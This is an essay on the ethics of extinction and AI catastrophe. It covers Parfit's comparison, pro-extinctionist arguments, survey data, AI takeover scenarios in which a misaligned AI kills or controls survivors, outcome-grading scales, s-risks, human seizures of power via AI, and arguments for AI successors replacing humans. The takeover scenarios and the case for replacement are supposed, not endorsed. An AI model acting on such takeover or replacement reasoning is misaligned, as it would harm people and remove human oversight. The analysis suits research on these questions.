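Humanity could also end because everyone chose to have no children and lived out a long life. Parfit notes that some optimists would not object to this, and neither would some pessimists, who think it wrong to inflict so much suffering on children. Anyone with an equivalence view should agree with them. Nobody in this case dies early or unwillingly, so a reader who still finds the ending bad must think something else has been lost. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, felt this so strongly that he called a universal refusal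 to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

Those who think the death of everyone is much worse than the death of almost everyone most often point to the lost wellbeing of future people. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that if humanity lasted another ten million years with a steady population and hundred-year lives, about 500 trillion more people would live. Estimates that include digital people living in computers across the reachable universe go up to 10^58. On the total view, extinction is bad mainly because it prevents all these lives, provided they would be good.

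This reason explains the enormous ratio in Parfit's comparison, but it also has an implication that many people will find hard to accept. Eight billion deaths are less than 0.002% of 500 trillion lives, so on the total view, the AI that persuades everyone not to have children causes nearly as great a loss as the AI that kills everyone with plagues. A defender can reply that killing is a much worse act even if the outcomes are of similar value. Narveson would reply that only the AI that kills has victims.

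Other people care about unfinished projects. Humanity might one day find a complete theory of the universe or establish lasting peace, and extinction would waste the work of everyone who had contributed. Coghlan writes that Parfit cared mainly about moral philosophy. Parfit thought religious assumptions had held the subject back, and that it could therefore still make more progress than any other. Coghlan finds this too narrow and would also include science, art, law and medicine.

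Another reason to think the death of everyone is much worse is that humans are the only known moral agents, meaning beings who can act for reasons of right and wrong. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued that if humans disappeared, morality would disappear from the universe with them, and he concluded that people must never make it impossible for such beings to exist.

Existing art and knowledge would also lose their audience. In Mary Shelley's 1826 novel *The Last Man*, the only survivor of a plague mourns poetry, philosophy, music and laughter as well as the dead. Scheffler explains this reaction by arguing that part of valuing something is wanting it to last. Someone who loves choral singing wants choirs to exist after their own death, whether or not that increases total happiness.

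Someone could accept all these grounds, but they differ in how much worse they make extinction than near-extinction. The loss of wellbeing grows with the number of people and the length of the future. But a project can be complete after a few thousand years, and a world with 80 million moral agents does not obviously contain less morality than one with 8 billion. People who care only about these other goods can think extinction is far worse than near-extinction without accepting that it is a million times worse. They may also have to ask whether an AI successor could finish the projects or act morally in humanity's place.

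### Whether an empty world would be better

David Benatar, the best-known living pro-extinctionist, argues that coming into existence always harms the person who exists, because never existing would have been better. He bases this on an asymmetry between pleasure and pain. For someone who exists, pleasure is good and pain is bad. If that person had never existed, the absence of pain would be good, but the absence of pleasure would not be bad, because nobody would miss it.

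Benatar rejects extinction by killing and accepts it only through people deciding not to have children. He would therefore condemn the AI that releases plagues but could welcome the one that persuades people to stop having children. Most pro-extinctionists agree that going extinct violently would be terrible, but they would add that the absence of people afterwards would be an improvement.

If every life is a net harm to the person who lives it, Parfit's extinction gap reverses, because the large future population that makes extinction so bad for him would only add to the harm. The war that kills 99% of people then leads to a billion years of further harm, while the death of everyone prevents that harm but involves another 80 million killings. If one only adds up harms, the death of everyone is far better, even though causing it would be wrong.

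Benatar's asymmetry is hard to accept, since it implies that a blissful life containing one pinprick is worse for its owner than no life. But one can doubt the value of humanity's survival without accepting the asymmetry. An essay in the New Statesman (2021) uses the philosopher C. I. Lewis's test, which judges an outcome by imagining going through all the experiences in it oneself. If God offered the essay's author every pain and pleasure that would occur if humanity survived, the author would not eagerly accept. A version of the essay on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog concludes that it is not obvious that anyone should deflect an asteroid heading for Earth, given how much suffering lies ahead for people and animals.

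The test is slanted, though, because one person would have to endure every torture in the future. In reality, those tortures would fall on some people, while others would have lives they were glad of. A person might refuse God's offer because its worst century terrifies them. Still, the refusal shows that adding up pleasures and subtracting pains may miss how bad the worst pains are.

Pettigrew raises a different worry, which applies even to people who think happy lives are good. He imagines a donor choosing between a Happy Future Fund, which works for a long and happy future, and a Quiet End Foundation, which works for a painless end to humanity. The Fund might secure a long future but fail to make it happy. He therefore assumes that a donation to the Fund raises the chance of a long happy future three times as much as it raises the chance of a long miserable one.

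Leaving aside the middling futures that Pettigrew also includes, suppose extinction has a value of zero and a billion years of misery is as bad as a billion years of happiness is good. A donor who goes by the average result should then support the Fund, because it raises the chance of happiness by three units for each unit it adds to the chance of misery. But a risk-averse donor gives extra weight to the worst possible results. If this donor weights misery four times as heavily, the Fund does more harm than good, and the Quiet End Foundation looks better. Pettigrew argues that moral decisions should reflect the risk attitudes of the people affected, with more weight for the cautious ones. He expects many readers to find the conclusion troubling and looks for ways to resist it. One way is to dispute the odds. If the Fund raised the chance of happiness by ten units for each unit of misery,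 the same donor would support it.

### How the public ranks the gaps

Parfit guessed that most people would disagree with him, and experiments have since supported the guess. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery seem more plausible. They then asked everyone who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order whether the gap between the first two or the last two was greater.

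The researchers gave other participants altered versions of the question. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras. In another, it made people sterile instead of killing them. A third added a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived, and a fourth promised survivors a very long future without war, crime or depression. The main study had 1,251 British participants. The researchers repeated it with 855 Americans, and repeated the original question and the version promising a utopia with 196 Oxford students. They also asked 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause.

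The table gives the share of people who thought the extinction gap greater, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
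| Promised utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

All the altered versions raised the share, although the effect of sterility in the US sample was not statistically significant. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. When killing is less prominent, or someone mentions the future, more people agree with Parfit. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to agree with him.

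The results don't show that the public would adopt Parfit's view if it thought harder. Half of the British participants and most of the Americans still thought the casualty gap was greater after the reminder. Answers shifted most when the question stipulated a utopia, which nobody can guarantee in real life. The choice of 80% probably also helped Parfit's view, because it leaves more survivors to rebuild and puts a fifth of the deaths in the extinction gap instead of a hundredth. Many of the people focused on existential risk may have chosen that cause because they had already read and accepted Parfit's argument.

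Choosing the casualty gap also doesn't make someone an equivalence theorist. A participant might think the end of all music and science would be a terrible further loss, but less terrible than 6.4 billion deaths. Coleman and colleagues found evidence of such thinking when they asked Americans why extinction would be bad. The most strongly endorsed reasons included the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people dying.

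Coleman's team, which includes Caviola, surveyed people in the United States and China but did not repeat the question about Parfit's gaps. No independent group appears to have repeated it either. In each sample, 66–70% said extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, and 7–9% said it would be good. Most people therefore reject pro-extinctionism, but about a quarter call extinction neither good nor bad, even when asked directly.

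The same surveys suggest that judging extinction to be bad has a limited effect on people's priorities. Americans ranked reducing the risk of extinction sixth of eight issues, below health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median respondent said extinction would need to be 30% likely this century to deserve top priority. In another experiment, first considering a risk to a city of one million people lowered participants' threshold for the whole world from 20% to 9.5%, but did not change how they would divide resources between extinction and other problems.

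### If the AI is gone afterwards

Parfit's argument only works if the survivors can rebuild. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* states the assumption that the remaining 1% eventually restore civilisation to something like its former level. If an AI releases a plague that kills 99% of people, and the AI then breaks down because no one is running its power stations, the argument depends on whether the 80 million survivors could recover.

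The 80 million survivors would almost certainly be numerous enough to avoid dying out from inbreeding. Estimates of the smallest human population with enough genetic diversity to persist run from about 150 to 40,000, and 80 million is 2,000 times the highest estimate. If deaths were spread evenly, a city of one million would still have 10,000 inhabitants. At a growth rate of 0.5% a year, 80 million people would become 10 billion in about 970 years, close to what Pettigrew assumes. At a tenth of that rate, it would take nearly ten thousand years, which is still a tiny fraction of a billion years.

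Having many survivors doesn't guarantee recovery, however. Whatever killed 99% of people might also kill the remaining 80 million, for example if the AI had poisoned the soil or boiled the oceans. The survivors would also need to feed themselves without modern supply chains and relearn much of what specialists had known. History offers partial evidence at best. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to half of Europe's people, and the population recovered within a couple of centuries, but most farms, churches and governments survived. No society has had to rebuild an industrial economy after 99% of people everywhere died at once.

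If the survivors rebuilt, they might also rebuild the technology that nearly killed them. They would have the catastrophe as a warning, but perhaps also old computers and research papers to work from. Parfit's argument depends heavily on whether they heeded the warning, since a recovered civilisation that faced a 20% risk of extinction every century would not last long.

Recovery is therefore likely enough in this case for Parfit's conclusion to hold, at least for people who accept the total view and expect the later danger to fall. If the survivors had only a 60% chance of rebuilding, near-extinction would preserve 60% of the expected future and lose 40%. The difference between near-extinction and extinction would still be larger than the difference between no catastrophe and near-extinction, but only by half.

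### If the AI stays in control

A takeover usually leaves the AI in power. Greenblatt expects many survivors to be spared because the AI cares about them slightly, which means it could have killed them. The Americas after 1492 are a grim parallel. Disease and conquest killed most of the indigenous population, by some estimates nine in ten. Many peoples survived and have tens of millions of descendants today, but the newcomers kept power over most of the land.

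The survivors of a takeover might therefore never regain the future that Parfit wanted to save. The following table uses Pettigrew's figures of 10 billion people and a billion years for the peaceful future, and assumes that 80 million people survive in each case. It counts only years of human life, regardless of how good they are.

| What happens next | Later years of human life | Larger gap |
|---|---|---|
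| The AI is gone and people rebuild within a thousand years | About 10 billion billion | Extinction gap, over a million times |
| The AI stays but lets the population grow back just as fast | About 10 billion billion | Extinction gap, over a million times |
| The AI keeps the population at 80 million for a billion years | 80 million billion | Casualty gap, 124 times |
| The survivors live another 40 years each and have no children | 3.2 billion | Casualty gap, about 3 billion times |

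The initial death toll and the value theory are the same in every row. The later population depends on what the AI allows, and that is enough to reverse Parfit's ranking. If the AI keeps 80 million people, most of the loss has already happened by the time 99% of people are dead, because the takeover has permanently cut the future population by 99%.

The survivors still matter on the total view. A billion years with 80 million people would contain about ten thousand times as many years of life as the 99% war destroys in Pettigrew's example. The extinction gap is still huge, but the casualty gap is now much larger.

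The years might not be equally good in each row either. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from Forethought, argues that people can greatly affect the value of the long-run future without changing the chance of an existential catastrophe, so that value depends on much more than whether humanity survives. Extinction could even be better than survival on the total view if life under the AI were miserable.

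The other further-loss grounds give less extreme results. Eighty million people in an AI's reserve would still be moral agents, and they could still sing, read and teach their children mathematics. Someone who mainly fears the end of those things may think extinction far worse than near-extinction, even if an AI controls the survivors. Someone who cares about unfinished projects might take less comfort in their survival, since the AI could forbid the projects or finish them itself. On an equivalence view, the AI's control matters only if it affects people's suffering and early deaths. Extinction would still involve 80 million more deaths than near-extinction, but those deaths count for less if those people would otherwise have lived in misery.

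The survivors might also regain control. If they do, they recover nearly the whole future. Suppose that if they fail, they live out their lives and leave no descendants. On the total view, the extinction gap is then larger than the casualty gap only if the chance of success is more than 50%. But even a one-in-a-thousand chance adds 10 million billion years of life on average, about three million times what the survivors have left to live. People who take the total view therefore have a strong reason to prefer survivors who might someday regain control to no survivors.

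A Cold War argument helps explain why permanence matters. People used to ask whether living under communism ("red") was better than dying in a nuclear war. McMahan (1986) objected that this question was too narrow because it left out people in other countries and, perhaps most importantly, the effects of nuclear war on future generations. Those generations gave people a strong reason to submit rather than fight a war that could end humanity, since an occupied country can one day become free. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. That reason is much weaker if the threat is an AI that can never lose power, because surrender would also take away future generations' freedom.

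The difference also affects what a government should build. Suppose it could pay for sealed shelters for 40,000 people, enough by the most cautious estimate to restart the species. If an AI released a plague and then broke down, the shelters would save only one person in 200,000, but on the total view they could save nearly everything of value. If the AI stayed in control, it could open the shelters at any time. On an equivalence view, the shelters would save at most 40,000 lives in either case, and someone who held that view would probably spend the money on vaccines.

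## Grading the futures that follow, for survivors and for the long run

An AI that kept 80 million people alive for a billion years could treat them well or keep them in cages. The death toll and the number of years lived would be the same in both cases, so some writers grade whole futures, counting everyone who will ever live and how well they fare.

### Seven grades, from strong utopia to strong dystopia

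Nate Soares and his MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger published a scale of this kind in 2022. It covers the part of the universe that humanity could reach before meeting the limit set by cosmic expansion or the borders of an advanced alien civilisation. For two of the upper grades, they describe a benchmark world and ask whether the future is at least as good.

| Grade | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Strong utopia | The future achieves at least 95% of its potential value |
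| Weak utopia | The future loses more than 5%, but is at least as good as a reachable universe full of computers running splendid civilisations of merely human minds, where people realise their potential without anyone forcing them along and far fewer bad things happen for no reason |
| Pretty good | Worse than that, but at least as good as using the same computers to run lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
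| Conscious meh | Worse than pretty good but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience, for example because an AI has turned everything into tiny, pointless molecular shapes |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe, but short of the worst |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physics allows |

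None of the definitions mentions how many people die. Suppose one AI kills everyone and turns the reachable universe into pointless shapes, while another leaves eight billion people living happily on Earth and turns the rest into pointless shapes. Each future would get one of the two "meh" grades, because one happy planet adds almost nothing to a total measured across galaxies. This helps explain why Soares cared so little about whether an AI might keep humans in something like an alien zoo.

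Soares then gave what he calls rough, off-the-cuff estimates of how likely each grade is under four assumptions about who shapes the future. In the first, humans solve every problem of aiming superintelligence at what they would ideally want. In the second, they somehow never build superintelligence or greatly enhance their own minds. In the third, a random alien species that has aligned its own superintelligence takes over. In the fourth, humans build a misaligned superintelligence.

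He ranks the fourth case lowest because he expects misaligned AI to leave the reachable universe without value, an outcome he grades "unconscious meh". He expects random aliens to do better on average, because minds that evolved probably share at least some aims with humans. But he guesses the odds are two or three to one against many advanced alien species being conscious, so he expects most alien futures to be "pretty good" or "meh".

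Soares gives his most detailed figures for humans without superintelligence. He puts the chance that evolved aliens eventually overpower them at 50%, the chance that misaligned AI built by aliens does at 30%, and the chance that humans keep control of their part of the universe at 20%. If they do keep control, his odds work out to about 14% for strong utopia, 68% for weak utopia, 3% for pretty good, 7% for each of the meh grades and 1% for weak dystopia. Humans who gave up superintelligence forever would have about a one-in-six chance of reaching either utopia by their own efforts (0.2 × 0.82). Soares concludes that giving it up permanently would be a terrible mistake, though he thinks building it with today's methods would be a worse one.

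A reader objected that the first case is good by definition and the fourth is bad by definition. That is largely true of the first, because little can still go wrong if humans have already aimed superintelligence at what they would ideally want. Soares's claim about the fourth is more substantive, because an AI that missed its developers' intentions might still create a great deal of happiness, though he thinks it almost certainly wouldn't.

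Another reader asked whose idea of value the scale uses. People can apply their own, though its defenders favour what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. One of them predicted that working this out from his brain alone would give the same final answer as working it out from everyone's. If he is right, the scale would measure much the same thing for everyone who uses it. If people would still disagree after ideal reflection, one person could rate a future a "strong utopia" and another could rate the same future "meh".

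### Survival times flourishing

In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) reduces the comparison to two numbers, Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, whether through extinction or permanent disempowerment. Flourishing is the average value of the future if that loss doesn't happen, as a share of the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. The expected value of the future is their product.

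He illustrates this with an 80% chance of survival and a future that, if we survive, is worth 10% of the best feasible one. Both figures are close to his own views. The expected value is then 8% of the best feasible future. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Leaving the risk unchanged and making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to just 12.5% would match the gain from eliminating the risk. With a 95% chance of survival and a future worth 5% of the best, the gain from making surviving futures as good as possible is 361 times the gain from eliminating the risk.

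The ratio depends heavily on how pessimistic one is about AI. Improving surviving futures offers a larger possible gain than preventing the catastrophe whenever the chance of survival is higher than the share of possible value that survivors are expected to achieve. With Irving's 50% chance that AI kills everyone, MacAskill's estimate that survivors achieve 10% of the possible value, and no other catastrophes, the ratio falls to 9. If survival were only 5% likely and MacAskill's estimate stayed the same, preventing the catastrophe would offer the larger gain. The same would be true with a 50% chance of survival if survivors were expected to achieve nearly all the possible value.

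MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse define the second number through gambles. They assign 0 to extinction with no worthwhile successor and 1 to a "best feasible future", one that goes better than 99.99% of the possibilities. Getting a future worth 0.1 for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of a best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. They call a future mostly great if it is worth more than 0.5.

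This definition makes low scores harder to believe. If a guaranteed future of peace, freedom and abundance is worth less than half of the best future, it is better to hope for a gamble with a 60% chance of something near the best and a 40% chance that everyone dies. On average, that gamble would kill 3.2 billion of the people now alive, so a simple person-affecting view would reject it unless the near-best future was vastly better for the survivors themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious, and add that hoping for the gamble doesn't commit anyone to taking it.

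### How a paradise could miss most of the value

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a future they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. Many people would be delighted with this and ask for nothing more.

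Common-sense utopia could still be a tiny fraction of what is possible. A galaxy has roughly a hundred billion stars. If each could support ten billion equally happy people, common-sense utopia would contain about one ten-billionth of the people that a single galaxy could. On the total view, it would then have lost nearly all the possible value, though nobody living there would notice, because the loss consists of people who never existed.

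The future could go wrong in ways other than its size. Societies might own digital minds as companies own software, and leave them far worse off than they could be. They might instead give those minds full voting rights and soon be outvoted by them, which would be a disaster if human values matter in some special way. They might also misunderstand what makes a life go well. A civilisation of striving artists and scientists would waste resources that could have supported much greater bliss if only pleasant experience counts. But if friendship and knowledge count too, blissful minds that know nobody and learn nothing would lack important parts of a good life, even if they filled a galaxy. The first settlers of space might also divide up its resources permanently before anyone had thought hard about how to share them.

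History gives some support to the worry that a rich and contented society might be making a large moral error. For most of the time since farming began, people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishments, often without seeing that anything was wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the suffering of farmed animals today may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries.

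One such error can ruin an otherwise excellent future if the future's value is the product of its scores on independent dimensions, such as freedom, happiness and diversity. Suppose there are six dimensions, each scored from 0 to 1. Scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02. In a simpler version with five dimensions and every score equally likely, the average future is worth 0.03, and one in a thousand is worth 0.48 or more.

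These results depend largely on the assumption that the scores are independent. In the five-dimension version, fewer than one future in a thousand scores above 0.5. If all five scores rose and fell together, about 13% would. Real societies probably fall in between, since a society that reasons well about digital minds is more likely to reason well about space, too.

MacAskill and Moorhouse have a more general argument that doesn't need the product. On many moral views, twice the resources can produce about twice the value, so a future has to use almost all the resources within reach in the best way to come near the maximum. Other views cap how good things can get. If the cap applies to the whole universe, humanity's share is so small that value still rises almost in proportion to what humans do. Someone can avoid the conclusion by holding that a few billion happy, free people are already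 about as good as a future can be, but MacAskill and Moorhouse find it surprisingly tricky to turn this into a plausible theory.

People might still hit a narrow target if they came to agree on what is best and pursued it, or if those who had worked it out traded with everyone else to get most of what they wanted. MacAskill and Moorhouse think neither is likely enough to rely on. They disagree here with the defender of the Soares–Bensinger scale who expected one person's ideal reflection to match everyone's. If he is right, aligned superintelligence and time to think might be enough to hit the target, and preventing a takeover would matter more than it does on MacAskill's numbers.

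Some objections still apply even if near-best futures are rare. The most important, which MacAskill raises himself, is that nobody knows how to make a good future better. With his figures, adding one percentage point to the value of surviving futures is worth eight times as much as adding one point to the chance of survival. If improving those futures is also more than eight times as hard, survival should come first. He names some promising areas, such as deciding what rights digital minds should have and preventing a few people from concentrating power, but these persuade him only that the two kinds of work are comparable in priority.

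Another objection is that a civilisation that survives can correct its mistakes. It might score 0.1 in its first century and 0.6 a thousand years later. MacAskill's model can account for this, because his second number covers the whole future, but that number would then be higher. He replies that advanced AI could soon make early decisions permanent, including the mistaken ones.

The model also assumes that any two futures can be ranked. Some people would say that a small world with deep traditions and a vast one full of strange digital minds are too different to compare. For them, "10% of the best" has no clear meaning. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that some such views are reasonable but leave them aside.

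### Futures worse than extinction

MacAskill's two numbers cover outcomes from extinction upwards, and he deliberately concentrates on making good futures better. But some futures could be worse than extinction. One concern is s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far.

Soares puts the chance of a strong dystopia at roughly zero in all four of his cases. This is limited reassurance, because the term covers only outcomes about as bad as physics allows. Ten trillion people in agony would fall well short of that. On his scale it would probably be a weak dystopia, which he also considers fairly rare.

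An s-risk can arise without cruelty. If digital minds can suffer, an AI or a human government might run trillions of them as workers and ignore their suffering because preventing it would slow production. Factory farming already treats tens of billions of animals a year this way, and most of the people who pay for it don't wish the animals harm.

Conflict is another possible cause. An AI that wanted something from a rival could threaten to torture minds the rival cared about, then carry out the threat to show it was serious. A rival that didn't care what happened to minds would be hard to threaten this way, so the danger depends partly on the rival having humane values.

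Developers might also come close to aligning an AI but fail terribly. An AI that cared about human feelings but had a distorted idea of them could do far more harm than one that cared only about molecular shapes. Soares similarly argues that conscious aliens are likely to produce both the best and the worst futures, because conscious beings are more likely to have aims that involve conscious experience. The essayist John David Pressman recalls Yudkowsky dismissing torture by AI because he thought developers wouldn't get close enough to alignment to build something capable of spite. Pressman answers that Microsoft's Bing chatbot briefly had a spiteful persona called Sydney. A chatbot's imitation of spite is weak evidence of what a superintelligence would want, but it does show that training on human writing can lead an AI to reproduce human vices.

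Whether such futures are worse than extinction depends on how much suffering counts against happiness. A future in which 95 of every 100 people live well and the other five live in torment is clearly better than an empty one if a tormented life is as bad as a good life is good. It is still better if torment counts ten times as much (95 against 50). The two sides balance at a weight of 19, and at a weight of 100 the future is much worse than an empty one. MacAskill estimates that suffering should count roughly four to ten times as much as happiness. He also expects suffering to be less common than missed opportunities for happiness and thinks s-risks are hard to reduce, so he suspects that work on the upside should usually come first, though he is far from certain.

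Some suffering-focused views hold that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst torment. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to prefer a dead world to almost any large civilisation, because among trillions of people a few will probably suffer such torment. They needn't share the pro-extinctionist belief that ordinary human life is a harm, and their preference doesn't permit killing anyone. The reason applies only if the world is really dead, because on these views an AI that killed everybody and then ran trillions of suffering digital minds would be worse than one that left people alone.

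The usual case for keeping humans in charge of AI is weaker by this measure. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Magnus Vinding, a philosopher who works on reducing suffering, takes the main motive for a pause to be giving safety work time to catch up so that humanity can stay in control. He doubts that human control is clearly safer when it comes to the worst outcomes. Factory farms, which humans control completely, support his doubt. But human societies include people who object to cruelty and sometimes win, as campaigners against slavery did, while there might be nobody to object under an AI indifferent to suffering.

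### When a few humans seize power instead

Human control could also mean control by very few humans. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argued in 2025 that a seizure of power by a person or small group using AI might be worse than a takeover by the AI itself. Companies train AI systems to be honest, patient and considerate, and can monitor them closely during training. Selfishness and cruelty often helped humans survive and reproduce, and they still help people advance in many careers. An AI of about human ability might therefore live up to human moral standards better than a person picked at random.

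However, neither ruler would be a random example of its kind. An AI that seized the world would have shown that its training had failed in at least one very important way, and a person who did so would probably be more ruthless than most. We should arguably lower our expectations more for the AI, because good behaviour during training was the main reason to expect it to be decent, whereas we already knew that some people want to be dictators.

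If only deaths count, a human seizure of power looks milder than an AI takeover. Dictators usually want subjects, and very few coups would kill half of humanity, which is Greenblatt's average estimate of the death toll from an AI takeover.

The long run is harder to judge. Most dictators would probably want familiar things, such as comfort, admiration and descendants, so they might fill space with reasonably good lives. A few might want their enemies to suffer forever. Suppose a human regime has a 90% chance of a future worth 10 and a 10% chance of one worth −100. The average is −1, slightly worse than the 0 we would get from an AI that kills everyone and fills the universe with worthless machinery. If the chance of the terrible future is 5% instead, the average rises to 4.5. The comparison can therefore depend on small differences in how likely one thinks extreme cruelty is.

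Advanced AI would make a dictator's character matter much more than it does today. Vinding, in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, observes that even North Korea's government is far from having absolute power. It needs soldiers and officials who might disobey, and its leaders die. A ruler with obedient superintelligence might not need anyone else's cooperation. *alignment to evil* makes a similar point about the organisation that builds superintelligence. Superintelligence could steer the world to any narrow target, so whoever solves alignment also chooses the target, and people who aren't committed to the common good may choose one that suits only themselves. Better alignment would then reduce the risk of an AI takeover but leave this danger unchanged or make it worse.

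### Seven things people mean by "doom"

People who discuss AI often ask each other for a "p(doom)", the probability that it all ends in disaster. Pressman used to give 12% in private, but he came to think that the question runs together outcomes that differ morally. He distinguishes seven, roughly from mildest to worst:

1. **Existential ennui.** Machines become better than people at everything, friendship included, and people feel that they no longer matter. Nobody has to die.
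2. **A lost paradise.** People who had hoped that AI would abolish death and scarcity get old age after all, or live on whatever minimum the AI's owners provide.
3. **Attrition.** Cheap autonomous weapons kill people faster than births replace them, and governments stop worrying about falling birth rates because machines are a better investment.
4. **A murderous successor.** AIs kill humanity and build a civilisation of their own, which Pressman guesses might be 70% as valuable as ours could have been.
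5. **The paperclipper.** An AI kills everyone and turns everything into something worthless, with paperclips as the standard example. Pressman puts this well below 1%.
6. **Recipes for ruin.** Somebody discovers an easy way to destroy civilisation, such as a synthetic bacterium that nothing in the ocean can resist.
7. **Damnation.** An AI keeps people alive and tortures them.

Pressman considers the third scenario most likely, and he points out that it might stop well short of extinction. The United States had about 26.5 million horses at their peak around 1920 and still had 6.7 million in 2023, a quarter as many. The same proportional fall would take the country's human population back to its 1906 level. His scenario is speculative, since it needs both a long series of wars and governments that don't mind depleting their populations. But it doesn't require superintelligence, so a treaty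 that banned only superintelligence wouldn't prevent it.

On the Soares–Bensinger scale, these dooms range from "damnation" in one of the dystopias to futures that could count as weak utopia, where people might well feel useless in a world full of splendid lives. Two people who both give a 20% chance of doom may therefore disagree about almost everything else. If one fears paperclippers and the other fears murderous successors, they expect the same number of deaths, but on Pressman's figures the second expects the disaster to leave 70% of the future's value intact. Pressman also imagines someone in 1900 who gives a 20% chance of doom from the greenhouse effect but could sensibly refuse to ban engines, because a 20% estimate doesn't specify what the doom is, how fast it would come or whether anyone could stop it later.

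Some people defend the question as a quick way to tell whether someone takes the danger seriously, and it may be good enough for that.

### Deaths now against the long run

The table below places six scenarios on both measures. In all six, by assumption, survivors fare equally well for the rest of their lives, and deaths are quick but not painless. Where later lives are "mostly good", one in a thousand contains severe suffering and the rest are worth living. The last three columns rank the scenarios from best (1) to worst by how people now alive fare, by total wellbeing, and on a strict suffering-focused view, on which no amount of happiness outweighs severe suffering.

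| Scenario | Deaths now | Later lives | People now alive | Total view | Strict suffering-focused view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle end: an AI takes over without violence, lets everyone grow old without having children, then fills space with worthless machinery | None | None | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Dictator: a man with obedient AI kills 1% of people, and his regime later runs digital workers in misery | 80 million | 1,000 trillion, all bad | 2 | 6 | 6 |
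| Decimation: an AI kills a tenth of humanity, then governs people well on Earth for about 8,000 years | 800 million | 1 trillion, mostly good | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| War of liberation: humans defeat an AI at the cost of half the population, and their descendants settle other stars | 4 billion | 1,000 trillion, mostly good | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Successors: AIs kill everyone and build a conscious civilisation | 8 billion | 700 trillion machine lives, mostly good | 5= | 2 | 4 |
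| Dead world: an AI kills everyone and leaves only worthless machinery | 8 billion | None | 5= | 5 | 2 |

Of the fifteen possible pairs among the six scenarios, only two are ranked the same way on all three views. The gentle end ranks above both the dead world and the dictator. The war of liberation ranks first on the total view because it leads to so many good lives, but next to last on the suffering-focused view because a trillion of those lives contain severe suffering. The dictator scenario looks nearly ideal on the view that counts only people now alive, since 99% of them survive and live well, but it ranks last on the other two views.

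The ranking depends heavily on two of the assumptions. The successors come second on the total view only if machines can have lives that go well; otherwise, that scenario ties with the dead world. The suffering-focused column also depends on giving suffering an extreme weight. If severe suffering counted ten times as much as happiness, which is the upper end of MacAskill's range, that column would match the total view exactly.

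## Could a future without humans be good?

An AI successor is an AI, or a civilisation of AIs, that takes humanity's place as the main shaper of the future. The case that such a world could be good, even if every human had died, has four steps:

1. The world is better when someone has good experiences or gets what they want.
2. It makes no difference who that someone is. A happy hour counts equally in any kind of body.
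3. AIs could have experiences or wants of the kind that count.
4. A civilisation of AIs could run far more minds than humanity ever will, for longer, with lives at least as good.

Anyone who accepts all four claims should agree that a world without humans could be worth more than a world with them. That doesn't mean the AIs people actually build would be happy, or that it is permissible to kill people to make room for AIs.

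### Shiller's case for replacing ourselves

The philosopher Derek Shiller defended replacing humans with artificial creatures in his 2017 paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. He starts from the principle, which most people accept, that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if it takes only a fairly small sacrifice from us. He then predicts that people may soon be able to build creatures with whatever physical and mental traits they choose, including creatures that might never get cancer, chronic pain or depression. Shiller concludes that if the Earth's resources could support either more humans or creatures with much better lives, people should arrange their own extinction and leave the planet to the creatures.

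The argument requires that the harm be small. A massacre would take everything from the people now alive, so the argument only fits a gentle method, such as having no more children. Even that would be a heavy loss to people who want a family. Almost everyone would also have to take part. If 99.9% of people had no children, the remaining 0.1% would still number 8 million, which is 200 times the highest estimate of the smallest population that could persist. Someone would have to stop them from having children, and forced sterilisation would not be a small harm.

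Shiller's principle is also easier to accept for grandchildren than for machines. People who clean up a river for their grandchildren usually expect them to exist anyway. The artificial creatures will exist only if somebody builds them, and on a person-affecting view, failing to build a creature deprives it of nothing. Shiller therefore needs something close to the total view.

### Whether the successors would feel anything

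AIs might write symphonies, argue about physics and say they are delighted, yet feel nothing. If value lies only in experience, a civilisation of such AIs would be worth no more than an empty planet.

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, thinks consciousness is probably not so rare. He points to octopuses, whose last common ancestor with humans was a very simple flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If octopuses and humans are both conscious, consciousness has arisen at least twice, in very different nervous systems. Many theories also explain consciousness by how a brain handles information. In global workspace theory, for example, a thought becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once, such as memory, speech and planning. An engineer could build a machine that does the same.

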